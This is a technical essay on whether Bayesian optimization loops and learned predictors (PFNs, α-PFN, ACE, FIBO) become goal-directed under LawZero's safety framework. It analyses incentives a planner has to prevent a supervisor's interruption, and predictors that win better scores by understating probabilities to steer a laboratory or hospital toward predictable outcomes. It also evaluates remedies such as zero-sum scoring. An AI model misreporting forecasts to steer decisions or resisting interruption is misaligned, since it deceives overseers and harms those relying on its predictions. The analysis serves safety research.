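The same test gives a mixed result for the loop. Suppose a supervisor plans to cancel every run above 200°C. EI may still propose 220°C, because neither the formula nor the surrogate includes the supervisor's plan. Now suppose the laboratory records each canceled run with a result of zero. The surrogate will learn to predict low results above 200°C, and the loop will probably move to lower temperatures. This change is harmless, and the supervisor wants it, but the loop has adapted to a person's behavior without being trained to do so.

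Using a predictor can create goal-directed behavior, but only if the use includes comparing possible actions by their predicted results and carrying out the best one. Expected improvement (EI) makes that comparison in a few lines of code, while a learned selection policy makes it somewhere in the network's weights. If a person reads a surrogate's predictions and then decides what to run, the goal belongs to the person, because the person makes the comparison.

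### Testing whether the loop adapts

Formal definitions of agency can make the question more precise. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse learns to go right because the cheese is usually there. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, it goes left instead. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe became wider.

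A thermostat also fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps sending the same signals. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights no longer change after training.

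A Bayesian optimization loop does better on this test than a thermostat. If someone swaps the high and low settings on a furnace before a search begins, the results will differ and the surrogate's predictions will change to match them. EI will then choose different settings, without anyone having to redesign or retrain anything.

Whether this makes the loop an agent depends on what counts as its behavior. If each experiment is a separate decision and the system learns about the world from earlier results, the loop adapts to the swapped furnace and counts as an agent. If the whole search is one decision process, its behavior is the fixed mapping from possible results to experiments. Swapping the furnace doesn't change that mapping, so the loop would count as an agent only together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which variables a model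 includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether they identify an agent at all.

The same reasoning applies to the Neural Acquisition Process, the learned policy described earlier. Its weights are frozen but it takes new results as input, so it meets or fails the definition in the same way as the loop with EI. The definition therefore gives little reason to attribute agency to a system with a learned rule but not to one with a fixed rule.

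Expected improvement (EI) maximizes a number inside a computer, not the strength of a real alloy, but a surrogate that learns from real experiments still connects it to the real world. *Discovering Agents* makes a similar argument about content recommenders. An earlier proposal was to have a recommender maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. However, developers usually fit such a model to past behavior. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system could therefore still influence people in a goal-directed way.

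### Two agents or one

The paper's closest parallel to a surrogate with a fixed rule is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor follows the critic's advice. In the paper's one-step version, the critic's objective is

W = −(R − Y)²

where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic only has to be accurate, and the actor only has to choose the action with the highest prediction.

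Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here, one pursuing accuracy and the other pursuing high predictions. If the model leaves out the internal details, the method identifies a single agent that pursues reward.

The researchers also say that it is tempting, but mistaken, to model only the critic as an agent. The actor and critic together try to influence the reward, but the critic's own objective doesn't require high rewards. An analysis of the critic's incentives would therefore conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which the researchers call incorrect "in an intuitive and practical sense". By the same reasoning, showing that a surrogate has no incentive to influence the results wouldn't show that the whole loop has no such incentive.

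The parallel isn't exact, because the critic learns from rewards that its own advice helped produce, whereas a prior-data fitted network finishes training on synthetic functions before a search begins. Calling the critic an agent also uses the word more broadly than LawZero does. LawZero is concerned about preferences between outcomes in the world, and accuracy on a fixed dataset is not such a preference.

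### Measuring how goal-directed the loop is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats the pursuit of a goal as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

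1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function.
2. Model a system that pursues this goal with some level of competence β, choosing each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). A β of zero gives random choice, and a very large β gives perfect choice.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real choices, and subtract the log probability that random guessing would give them.

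In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best model predicts this with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

If one candidate always has the highest EI and the loop always runs it, the loop gets the maximum score for the goal of one-step improvement. That maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, per experiment with two candidates and ln 2,048, or 7.6, with 2,048. With the longer list, an observer has more evidence that the choices aren't random, which is also how MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure, but the loop is no more dangerous.

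The researchers prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a surrogate whose predictions nobody uses scores zero for finding strong alloys. Once an acquisition rule uses those predictions, they affect the results, and the proof no longer applies.

A surrogate trained only for accuracy can look fully goal-directed when a fixed rule acts on its predictions. Suppose one of two alloys is strong, the surrogate always identifies the strong one, and a program tests whichever alloy it identifies. This has the same structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so the surrogate scores 0.69 for obtaining strong alloys.

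Changing the program would distinguish an honest surrogate from a system that seeks strong alloys. If the program runs the alloy that the surrogate *doesn't* name, an honest surrogate still names the strong one, so the laboratory gets the weak one every time. A system that sought strong alloys would start naming the weak one. The standard measure doesn't capture this difference because it scores reliably failing at a goal the same as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version in a footnote. On that version, the honest surrogate's score falls from 0.69 to −0.69 after the change, while the strength-seeking system still scores 0.69 once it has adapted.

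Developers could run a similar check on a real surrogate by pairing it with two acquisition rules, one that selects for high results and one that selects for low results, and testing whether its predictions differ when the data are the same. A prior-data fitted network's predictions should not differ, because its input contains no information about which rule will use them.

The measure is also easier to apply to the fixed rule, because the observer already knows which utility function to test for EI. With a learned policy, the observer may have to search a class of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the policy's choices. The paper extends the measure to this case, but the search could miss the real goal if the class doesn't include it.

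### What limits a fixed rule

The loop therefore has a goal by LawZero's definition, but this doesn't make it dangerous. LawZero mainly worries about goals that nobody specified, whereas people wrote EI's goal and anyone can read it.

Writing the goal into a fixed rule helps against hidden goals, but a capable enough system could still seek power or try to stay switched on to achieve the written goal. Defenders of the fixed rule therefore need to point to other limits, some of which depend on the rule looking only one step ahead or choosing from a short list.

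| Limit on the loop | If the design space is open-ended | If the rule plans many steps |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the goal and can read it | Survives, but there are more unintended ways to achieve it | Survives, but the choices are harder to foresee |
| The rule looks one experiment ahead | Weakens, because one "experiment" could be a long plan | Disappears |
| The loop has no memory beyond the data | Disappears if an action can store information elsewhere | Survives, but the rule can choose results for their later use |
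| The loop can only choose listed actions | Disappears | Survives |

The one-step limit removes any reason for the system to stay switched on. In the earlier problem with three experiments, S yields 0.6 for certain, while either L yields 1 and R yields 0, or the reverse. There is time for two experiments, but a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the search after the first.

EI runs S because its score doesn't include the possible interruption. A two-step planner that accounts for the supervisor starts with L. The best result then averages 0.5 if the search stops there and is 1.0 if it continues, so the overall average is 0.75. Without the risk of interruption it would be 1.0, so preventing the interruption would raise the planner's score by 0.25 and leave EI's unchanged.

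The planner can't act on this if its only options are S, L and R. The danger appears when a rule both plans ahead and has an option that affects the supervisor. Planning far ahead over a fixed list of alloy compositions is much less worrying, because choosing a composition can't disable the stop button.

The one-step limit is weaker than it looks if the design space is open-ended, because a single step can be a large action. If the candidates are programs that run on the laboratory's computers, one candidate could carry out a plan lasting weeks. EI would compare such programs by their predicted results, so it could choose one that acquires more computing power if the surrogate predicted that this would lead to a better measurement.

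Bengio and colleagues present the Predictor's lack of memory as a protection against strategies that need to carry information from one query to the next. This protection is also weaker in the loop, because the table of results carries information forward. People can inspect the table if it contains only settings and measurements, but they would have more trouble inspecting what is carried forward if the experiments could write files or send messages.

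The strongest protection is therefore the list of permitted actions. It doesn't depend on the surrogate or the rule, and it still works if the rule plans many steps ahead. But it would protect a laboratory with a learned selection policy just as well, so it isn't a reason to prefer learning only the surrogate.

### Rules that seek information

A laboratory could try to avoid a preference for high results by using a rule that chooses experiments for the information they are expected to provide. Such a rule still maximizes an expected utility, but the utility is the reduction in uncertainty, not the result.

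The difference is clearest in the last round of a search. In the problem with S, L and R, a planner that values L only because it improves the next choice has no reason to run it when only one experiment remains, so it runs S. A rule that seeks information still runs L or R, because either one reveals which of them yields 1, a gain of one bit. Kenton and colleagues distinguish final goals from means with a test of this kind, in which they cut the link between a variable and its later effects and check whether the system still responds to the variable. By this test, information is a final goal for the rule but only a means for the planner.

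How neutral such a rule is depends on what it is designed to find out. Entropy search chooses points to gain information about the maximum. Reversing the sign of every result would make it search for the minimum instead, so the rule still depends on which results people consider good.

The version in LawZero's 2025 paper, which chooses experiments to find out which theory is true, is more neutral. In the earlier example with two theories about an additive, experiment 1 would provide 0.53 bits even if "success" and "failure" were swapped. The rule favors neither result, but it does favor worlds in which somebody runs the experiment over worlds in which nobody does. Under LawZero's definition, that is still a preference between outcomes, and it creates the tampering risk mentioned earlier.

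Because the rule is neutral between results, it also doesn't avoid bad ones. Suppose a mixture has a 95% chance of exploding under one of two equally probable theories and a 5% chance under the other. Testing the mixture would yield 0.71 bits, so the rule would choose it over the experiment that yields 0.53. EI would tend to avoid the mixture if an explosion counted as a very poor result and other candidates looked better. A laboratory could subtract a penalty for explosions from the information gain, but the rule would then no longer be neutral between results.

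## Networks trained to predict the optimum or the value of an experiment

Some networks learn only to predict, but their predictions replace some or all of the acquisition rule. One kind predicts how useful each possible experiment would be. Another predicts where the best setting lies, so a laboratory can test that setting. Unlike a selection policy trained on regret, these networks are trained without a reward.

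These networks separate two properties that a prior-data fitted network (PFN) combined with expected improvement (EI) has together. A training signal is predictive if it scores an answer only by how well its probabilities match the facts, never by what happens when somebody uses the answer. A rule is readable if a person can look at the formula and the predictions and work out why the system chose an experiment. A system can have either property without the other:

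| | Readable rule | Rule hidden in the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictive training signal** | PFN with EI | Network that predicts the best setting, which the laboratory then tests |
| **Reward for good results** | Surrogate adjusted until its searches with EI go well | Selection policy trained on regret |

### Predicting the value of one more result

Besides using PFNs as surrogates, Müller and colleagues took a small step toward learning the rule. EI values an experiment for the result it may produce. The knowledge gradient, another hand-written rule, values it for how much the result would raise the surrogate's best prediction anywhere in the range:

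KG(x) = E[τ(D plus the result at x)] − τ(D)

Here τ(D) is the highest mean that the surrogate predicts for any setting, given the results D. In the earlier problem, S yields 0.6 for certain and either L or R yields 1. The highest predicted mean is 0.6 at the start. After a test of L it is always 1, because the result shows which of L and R yields 1. L therefore scores 0.4 and S scores 0, so the knowledge gradient tests L first, as the two-step planner did.

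The usual calculation is slow. For each candidate, the software imagines many possible results, and for each of those it searches the whole range for the new highest mean. With 100 imagined results and 100 settings to check, that takes 10,000 predictions per candidate. Müller and colleagues instead train a network to predict the answer:

1. They train a PFN to predict outcomes in the usual way.
2. They train it to predict how the mean varies across the range, and use the level that only one setting in 1,000 exceeds as an estimate of τ.
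3. They add one more result to a synthetic dataset, estimate τ for the larger dataset, and train the network to predict this number from the candidate x and the original data alone.

In step 3 the network isn't given the extra result, so it predicts a distribution over the values τ might take. The mean of that distribution minus τ(D) is the knowledge gradient. A single network does all of this, with an extra input that switches between ordinary predictions and the new score.

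An optimizer still has to find the candidate with the highest score. The best results came from a mixture that uses either the learned score or EI at each step, chosen by coin flip. On the four HPO-B search spaces with three or fewer adjustable settings, this mixture did considerably better than EI alone. The evidence is narrow, since the researchers chose small search spaces partly because the learned score was easier to train there. However, they chose the mixture using other search spaces, which makes a lucky choice less likely.

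### Predicting information gain

In *α-PFN*, Rakotoarison and colleagues apply a similar method to entropy search, the family of rules that choose experiments for what they reveal about the maximum. The calculation relies on the fact that learning a result would reduce uncertainty about the maximum by the same amount as learning the maximum would reduce uncertainty about the result. The second reduction is easier to work with because the result is a single number.

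The first of their two networks, the base PFN, predicts the result at x. In training, the researchers sometimes also tell it the location of the function's maximum, its height, or both. For each synthetic function they can then compare the uncertainty of two predictions:

gain = H(result, given the data) − H(result, given the data and the true maximum)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second network, α-PFN, learns to predict this gain without being told the maximum.

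Suppose the maximum is equally likely to lie in region A or region B. An experiment has a 90% chance of success if the maximum is in A and a 50% chance if it is in B, so the overall chance is 70% and the entropy of the outcome is 0.88 bits. If a training function has its maximum in A, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the target is a gain of 0.41 bits. If the maximum is in B, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the target is −0.12 bits. α-PFN can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns a distribution with a mean of 0.15 bits, which is the expected information gain. The estimator in LawZero's 2025 proposal also learns an average from single noisy draws.

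The paper proves that this mean equals the entropy search score if the base PFN is exact. Any error in the base PFN carries over into the targets.

Most of the effort went into preparing the training functions. Finding their maxima took about 40,000 processor-hours, and each network then trained on 100 million datasets. The researchers also had to decide where to place the data points, because a real search clusters its experiments around promising settings. Records of real entropy searches would have been ideal, but producing them requires a finished surrogate, which the paper calls a "chicken-and-egg problem". Instead, a short program imitates the clustering by placing some points at random and others near the best result so far. Imitating the clustering mattered more as the number of inputs grew.

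α-PFN replaces the formula that scores candidates and nothing else. The sample code on the *α-PFN* project page passes the network to a standard optimizer, which searches for the highest score just as it would with a hand-written rule.

The researchers compared α-PFN on 15 tasks with conventional entropy search, which used a Gaussian process with the same prior. α-PFN was 1.6 to 72 times faster. On a test function with six inputs, one version took 19 minutes of computing per search instead of 172. Search quality was usually close, although the version that considers only the maximum's value often did worse than its Gaussian process counterpart on HPO-B. EI also performed strongly there, so making entropy search faster doesn't necessarily make it the better choice.

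### Predicting where the optimum lies

A network can also predict the optimum directly instead of scoring experiments. In *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference*, Chang, Loka and colleagues (2024) present the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), a transformer that uses the results so far to predict the outcome at any setting, the location of the optimum, and its value. They minimize functions, which is equivalent to maximizing the same functions with the sign reversed.

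Training needs functions whose lowest point is known. Searching for that point in millions of complicated functions is expensive, so ACE's developers choose the point first and build the function around it:

1. They choose how smooth the function should be, by drawing a kernel and its settings.
2. They draw a location for the optimum at random, and a value that is plausible for functions of this kind. One time in ten they make it unexpectedly low.
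3. They draw a function from the Gaussian process that passes through this point.
4. They reshape the function so that no other point is lower, and then shift the whole function up or down at random.

*You can just predict the optimum*, a blog post about ACE by one of its developers, writes the reshaping as

y′ = y_opt + |y − y_opt| + ⅕ ‖x − x_opt‖²

If the chosen optimum is −2 and the function dips to −2.3 at a distance of 1 from the optimum, the second term reflects the dip to −1.7 and the third raises it to −1.5. The label is therefore always right, but every training function contains a shallow bowl centered on the optimum, which real problems may lack.

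Training minimizes the negative log likelihood of the true answers, as with a PFN. The developers give questions about the optimum extra weight, because each function has only one optimum but many data points. This doesn't bias the answers, because the extra weight is the same whatever the true answer is, unlike double-counting one outcome, such as an explosion.

A program can use ACE's predictions to choose an experiment in two ways. The simpler way is to draw a value for the optimum from the predicted distribution, accepting only values that beat the best result so far by at least a small margin. If the results so far run from 2 to 7, for example, the value has to be below 1.95. ACE then predicts where the optimum would be if it had that value, and the program draws a location from this prediction and tests it. The other way is to draw 20 candidates from ACE's predictions of the optimum's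 location, calculate how much testing each would reveal about the optimum's value, and test the most informative one.

Chang and colleagues compared regret curves on benchmark functions and found that the information-based version often beat the simpler one and often matched a Gaussian process using the same rule. ACE can also take a user's guess about the optimum's location as an input, and this improved its searches significantly. The guesses in that test were good because the researchers generated them around the true optimum.

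### Testing the predicted optimum directly

The most direct design is FIBO, introduced in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2025). A trained network takes the results so far and samples the next setting to test from its predicted distribution for the location of the maximum. FIBO has no separate surrogate and no score to maximize.

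The researchers drew functions from an approximate Gaussian process, found each maximum by climbing from several starting points, and evaluated each function at random points to make a dataset D. The loss was −log p(x* | D), where x* is the true location of the maximum. They trained one model for problems with three inputs and another for problems with four, each on 70,000 pairs of datasets and maxima.

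This procedure amounts to Thompson sampling. Under that rule, the chance of running x is the chance that a function drawn from the posterior peaks at x:

P(run x) = P(x is the maximum | D)

FIBO learns to predict the distribution on the right-hand side. Sutter and colleagues prove that its average loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and this distribution, plus a constant, so a perfectly trained FIBO would choose experiments with the same probabilities as Thompson sampling.

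In the problem with S, L and R, the correct prediction is a 50% chance that the maximum is at L, 50% at R, and zero at S. A program that samples from this prediction tests L or R first. If the result is 0, the predicted probability for the other point becomes 100%, and the program tests it next. The program always finishes with 1.0, while EI averages 0.8. Sampling from a correct prediction of the maximum's location can therefore be a better policy than a common hand-written rule, even though the network was never rewarded for search outcomes.

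Thompson sampling can do worse than a policy that plans ahead. Suppose one of 100 mixtures is good, and a chemical analysis would show which. With time for two experiments, a planner runs the analysis and then tests the right mixture. Thompson sampling never runs the analysis, because the analysis can't be the best mixture. It tests two mixtures instead and has a 2% chance of finding the good one.

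The ACE paper warns of another problem. After a few good results, the predicted location of the optimum may be close to the best setting so far, and drawing from the prediction would then keep testing the same area. ACE therefore only accepts values that would improve on the current best. FIBO has no such condition, but Sutter and colleagues tested it in batches of at least ten experiments. If 80% of the probability lies near the current best, a single draw lands there 80% of the time, but all ten draws in a batch do so only 11% of the time. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well FIBO would work in laboratories that run one experiment at a time.

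Each search had 200 evaluations. The scores below give the share of the distance from the starting result to the best known result that each method covered:

| Tasks | Batch size | Gaussian process with log EI | PFN surrogate | FIBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from FIBO's prior | 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Functions from FIBO's prior | 50 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Standard test functions | 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
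| Standard test functions | 50 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Simulated chemistry | 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Simulated chemistry | 50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

On the chemistry tasks with batches of 50, FIBO took 0.17 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the Gaussian process and 348 seconds for the PFN surrogate, which had to build each batch one point at a time.

Sutter and colleagues report no significant difference in search quality on the chemistry tasks. That doesn't show the methods are equally good, and FIBO had the lowest average score at every batch size. The study also has no Gaussian process baseline with ordinary Thompson sampling, so it can't separate the effect of the learned prediction from the effect of Thompson sampling itself. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) develops the same idea with diffusion models, which are used in many image generators,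 and reports promising results against Gaussian processes.

### How much of the rule remains

| | Learned knowledge gradient | α-PFN | ACE | FIBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training signal** | Log likelihood of the best predicted mean after one more result | Log likelihood of the drop in entropy once the maximum is known | Log likelihood of outcomes and of the optimum's location and value | Log likelihood of the maximum's location |
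| **Meaning of the output** | Value of an experiment for later predictions | Information an experiment would give about the maximum | Probabilities for outcomes and for the optimum | A setting drawn from the probable locations of the maximum |
| **Fixed rule that remains** | Run the highest score, alternating at random with EI | Run the highest score | Accept only improvements and draw a location, or run the most informative candidate | Run whatever the network outputs |
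| **Check against a correct answer** | Slower calculation with the same network's ordinary predictions | Slower calculation with the base PFN | Known optimum of a synthetic function; measured outcomes in a real search | Maximum of a synthetic function, found by numerical search |

### The argument that these are still predictors

Each of these designs trains a network to predict a target that is fixed before the network makes its prediction. For ACE and FIBO, the target is a property of the synthetic function. For α-PFN and the learned knowledge gradient, it also depends on an earlier stage of training. None of the training signals depends on whether a search succeeded.

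In the problem with S, L and R, a reward for good results leaves a tie between starting with L and starting with R. For a network that predicts the maximum, the only correct answer is 50% for each, and a random number that the laboratory can record determines the choice between them.

Training a network to predict the location of the true maximum also removes the incentive to exploit faulty measurements. A false high reading increases a reward based on the best recorded result, but it does not make the prediction more accurate. If the synthetic data included such faults, the network would learn to discount them.

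On this view, FIBO is no more goal-directed than a geologist's map of probable ore deposits. The map is useful mainly to people who want ore, and they may drill where it shows the highest probability, but the geologist could still have aimed only to make it accurate.

### The argument that the rule has only moved

Training a network to predict doesn't guarantee that its behavior will lack a goal. Computers have completely solved chess endgames with few pieces, so developers could use a table of correct answers to train a network to predict the best move in each position. Every training target would be a mathematical fact, and no game would earn a reward. If the network were connected to a chessboard, it would still play to win, which LawZero itself gives as an example of having a goal.

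FIBO resembles this chess network. A program that uses EI compares possible experiments during the search. For FIBO, the researchers' software made the comparison earlier, when it climbed each synthetic function to find its maximum, and the network learned to reproduce the result. The same question applies to Geminiani and Klein's selection network, which also learns without a reward.

The comparison is also harder to inspect when it happens inside the network. Suppose a system proposes a run at 240°C when every test so far was below 100°C. With EI, a chemist can check the predicted mean and standard deviation to see whether the predicted result is good or only very uncertain. FIBO can provide an estimate of how likely the maximum is to be at 240°C, but not a prediction of the result there.

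A real search also provides little evidence about whether such a prediction is right. Each new experiment tests an ordinary surrogate's prediction. After 100 experiments, a laboratory can count how many results fell within the surrogate's 95% intervals, which should be about 95. FIBO's predictions are about the true maximum, which usually remains unknown even when the search ends. Researchers can check their calibration on synthetic functions, but real materials may behave differently.

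LawZero's requirement that explicit, audited criteria govern every choice in the scaffold provides little oversight of FIBO. FIBO's scaffold is completely explicit, but its only instruction is to run the experiment the network outputs, so an auditor could approve it without learning anything about how the system selects experiments.

### Which property each design keeps

The first argument is right about the training signal, and the second is right about the rule. All four designs are trained to predict, so they avoid the main concern about policies trained on regret, which is that training reinforces whatever produces good results. This holds only if developers also choose between trained versions by predictive accuracy. If they instead chose the version of ACE that finds the best optima, they would reintroduce a reward through that choice.

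The designs differ in how much of a readable rule they keep. With α-PFN and the learned knowledge gradient, anyone can read what the score is supposed to measure and that the candidate with the highest score is chosen, but not how the network arrived at a particular score. A laboratory can partly make up for this by recalculating some scores without the network, which is slower. It should include candidates that the network ranked low, because checking only the top candidate wouldn't reveal that a good or safe option had been scored too low.

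ACE keeps more of the selection rule explicit. Its preference for better results is a visible condition in the program, and its predicted outcomes can be checked against its predicted optimum. If it predicts a poor outcome at the probable optimum, at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

FIBO keeps only the predictive signal. A laboratory could restore a readable rule by drawing many settings from FIBO and letting a separate PFN with EI choose among them, much as ACE draws 20 candidates before scoring them. FIBO would then only produce the shortlist. People could see why the system preferred one setting on the shortlist to another, but not why a setting was missing from it.

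## How the choice of experiments can feed back into the predictor's training

A network trained purely to predict can stop being purely a predictor once a laboratory uses it to help choose experiments. The network's predictions influence which experiments the laboratory runs, and the laboratory only sees the results of those experiments. If those results then feed into the network's training score, the network can improve its score either by predicting more accurately or by steering the laboratory toward experiments that are easier to predict.

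### When a false prediction scores better

The theory of this problem begins with a single expert who advises a decision maker, here a laboratory. Suppose experiment A has a 60% chance of success and experiment B has a 10% chance. The expert knows this and reports a probability of success for each experiment. The laboratory runs the experiment with the higher reported probability and scores the expert by the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the result.

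- An honest expert reports 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The laboratory runs A, and the expected score is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673.
- A dishonest expert reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The laboratory runs B, and the expected score is 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325.

The false report scores better, although it cuts the laboratory's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

The log score still rewards honesty about the experiment that the laboratory runs. If the expert got B chosen by reporting 0.7 for it, the expected score would fall to −1.119. But B's result is easier to predict than A's, so an honest forecast has a better expected score on B than on A. The expert therefore gains by understating A's chance of success so that the laboratory runs B instead. This false report is hard to detect because A is never tested. After 1,000 rounds, B will have succeeded about 100 times, as the expert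 predicted, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong.

The bias is toward predictable results, whether good or bad. If A had a 95% chance of success, an honest report would earn −0.199 and the expert would have no reason to steer the laboratory away from it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example in which the predictable result is the bad one. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a predictor is scored only on the treatment the hospital chooses, it gets its best score by claiming that the risk with extra care is above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care.

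*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes an expert's report as a table with one row of probabilities for each action. The decision maker takes one action and sees only its outcome, so the other rows go unchecked.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't easily solve the problem. Othman and Sandholm (2010) prove that if the decision maker always takes the action with the highest predicted chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives the right incentives. They did construct an asymmetric rule that works.

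One such rule is the negative squared error plus one point whenever the experiment succeeds. An honest expert would then expect a score of 0.36 from A and 0.01 from B, so the expert would no longer gain by steering the laboratory to B. But the extra point works by giving the expert the laboratory's own preference for success, which LawZero wants to keep out of its Predictor.

### Scoring rules that restore honesty

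Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, keep the expert neutral by randomizing the choice. The laboratory runs every experiment with some positive probability and divides the expert's score by the probability of the experiment it ran. Rare choices then count for more, which exactly offsets their rarity:

expected score = Σ P(run a) × s(a) / P(run a) = Σ s(a)

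Here s(a) is the expected ordinary score for experiment a. The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing them. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same formula to train agents.

Randomizing the choice of experiment removes the incentive to misreport only if each score is also divided by the probability of running that experiment. Suppose the laboratory runs the higher-rated experiment 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Without the division, understating A still raises the predictor's expected score, because the laboratory usually runs B and only occasionally tests the false prediction about A.

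Hudson points out practical problems with the randomized method. People can't credibly promise to take a very bad action at random, and they may not know the exact probabilities behind their own choices. Training also needs a huge amount of data if some probabilities are tiny. An experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of running would have its score multiplied by 1,000 whenever it ran. In a chemistry laboratory, every candidate would need some chance of selection, including any explosive ones.

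Hudson instead proposes having two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. The decision maker takes the most favorable prediction for each action and then chooses the best action. If the laboratory switches to a more predictable experiment, every predictor's score rises equally, so their rewards don't change.

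In the example, suppose both predictors understate A. The laboratory then runs B, and both score zero. Either predictor could do better by honestly reporting 0.6 for A, because the laboratory would then run A and that predictor would beat its rival by 1.145. The outcome is therefore unstable when both reports are false, although it is stable when both are honest.

| Scoring method | Honest report | Report of 0.05 for A |
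|---|---|---|
| Chosen experiment only, no randomizing | −0.673 | −0.325 |
| 90/10 random choice, ordinary score | −0.638 | −0.474 |
| 90/10 random choice, score divided by probability | −0.998 | −2.143 |
| Competition with an honest predictor | 0 | −1.145 |

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can make honesty optimal while the decision maker always takes the preferred action. So the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. A decision maker can still handle a large list of candidates by repeatedly halving it to find the best one, which takes about 11 rounds for 2,048 candidates.

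The main theorem assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. The arrangement also gives predictors little incentive to be accurate about experiments that the laboratory doesn't run, although choosing some experiments at random from the acceptable ones can fix this. LawZero's theorem considers only a single predictor, so as stated it would not cover this arrangement.

### Hudson's experiment

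Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favored the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson deliberately gave the predictor an incentive to steer by making each training update account for how a change in the prediction would change the decision.

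Without any remedy, the model became most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the model's overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring worked both when the model competed with an identical copy of itself and when random changes to the network produced two different predictions.

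A second test started with models that had already learned to steer and compared three ways to remove the behavior. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as training that ignored the effect of predictions on decisions. Competition between two different predictions worked faster than ignoring the effect and removed more of the steering.

The simulation shows that a purely predictive score can damage the predictions if training also rewards their effect on decisions. It is small, and Hudson built the incentive into the training on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce steering. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of training in a separate requirement (3.28), under which no training signal may pass back to the Predictor through released predictions when training simulates their effects.

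### Why offline training avoids the problem

The training of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) avoids the problem without a special scoring rule. The training program chooses test points at random, without using the network's predictions, and scores the predictions at all of them. In the example, it would score the predictions for both A and B, giving a total of −0.998 for the honest predictions and −2.143 for the dishonest ones, the same as with the randomized method. A laboratory has to run bad experiments to get this protection, but a simulation can evaluate them with almost no computation. The network's weights stay fixed during the real search, so the results can't train it to steer the choice of experiments.

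A possible drawback of training on evenly spread points is that real searches cluster their experiments around promising settings. An early study by Maraval and colleagues found that a PFN trained this way was less accurate on unevenly spread data. Müller and colleagues report that the problem disappeared with much longer training. This is useful for safety as well as accuracy, because it removes one reason to train on points chosen by a real search.

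Hudson lists several ways in which a predictor could still learn to steer when no training update takes its influence into account:

- The network might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or customers might favor predictors for reasons that reward steering.
- A network trained on historical data might behave differently once it can affect the results.
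- Future training methods might not work through gradual updates of this kind.

For a small PFN trained on random functions, the most realistic concern is selection by developers, because it is already normal engineering practice.

### Choosing a prior by its search results

In the 2023 PFN study, Müller and colleagues used search results to choose the prior on which the predictor was trained. They set aside seven search spaces from the HPO-B tuning benchmark. For each type of prior, they tried many settings, ran searches on these seven spaces, and kept the settings whose searches ranked best on average. For the prior based on neural networks, the settings included the range of layer counts and the amount of noise. However, they chose the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss, which depends only on the predictions.

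Choosing a prior by how well searches perform can favor one that gives inaccurate predictions. The earlier candidate A has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and B has a mean of 0.9. Suppose B's correct standard deviation is 0.3, but one prior leads the PFN to predict 0.5. Expected improvement (EI) then picks B instead of A. If the extra exploration happens to help on the validation tasks, the developers will keep this prior, even though its average log score for B is 0.19 lower than with the correct standard deviation. The PFN would still learn the correct posterior for that prior, but the developers would have chosen the prior for its effect on searches.

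LawZero's Requirement 3.36 bans selecting a predictor for the consequences of using it, but doesn't mention the prior. Bengio and colleagues separately list a neutral prior and dataset as parts of their safety case, and a prior chosen for low regret isn't neutral in this sense. If developers train several PFNs and keep the one that searches best, they also violate Requirement 3.36.

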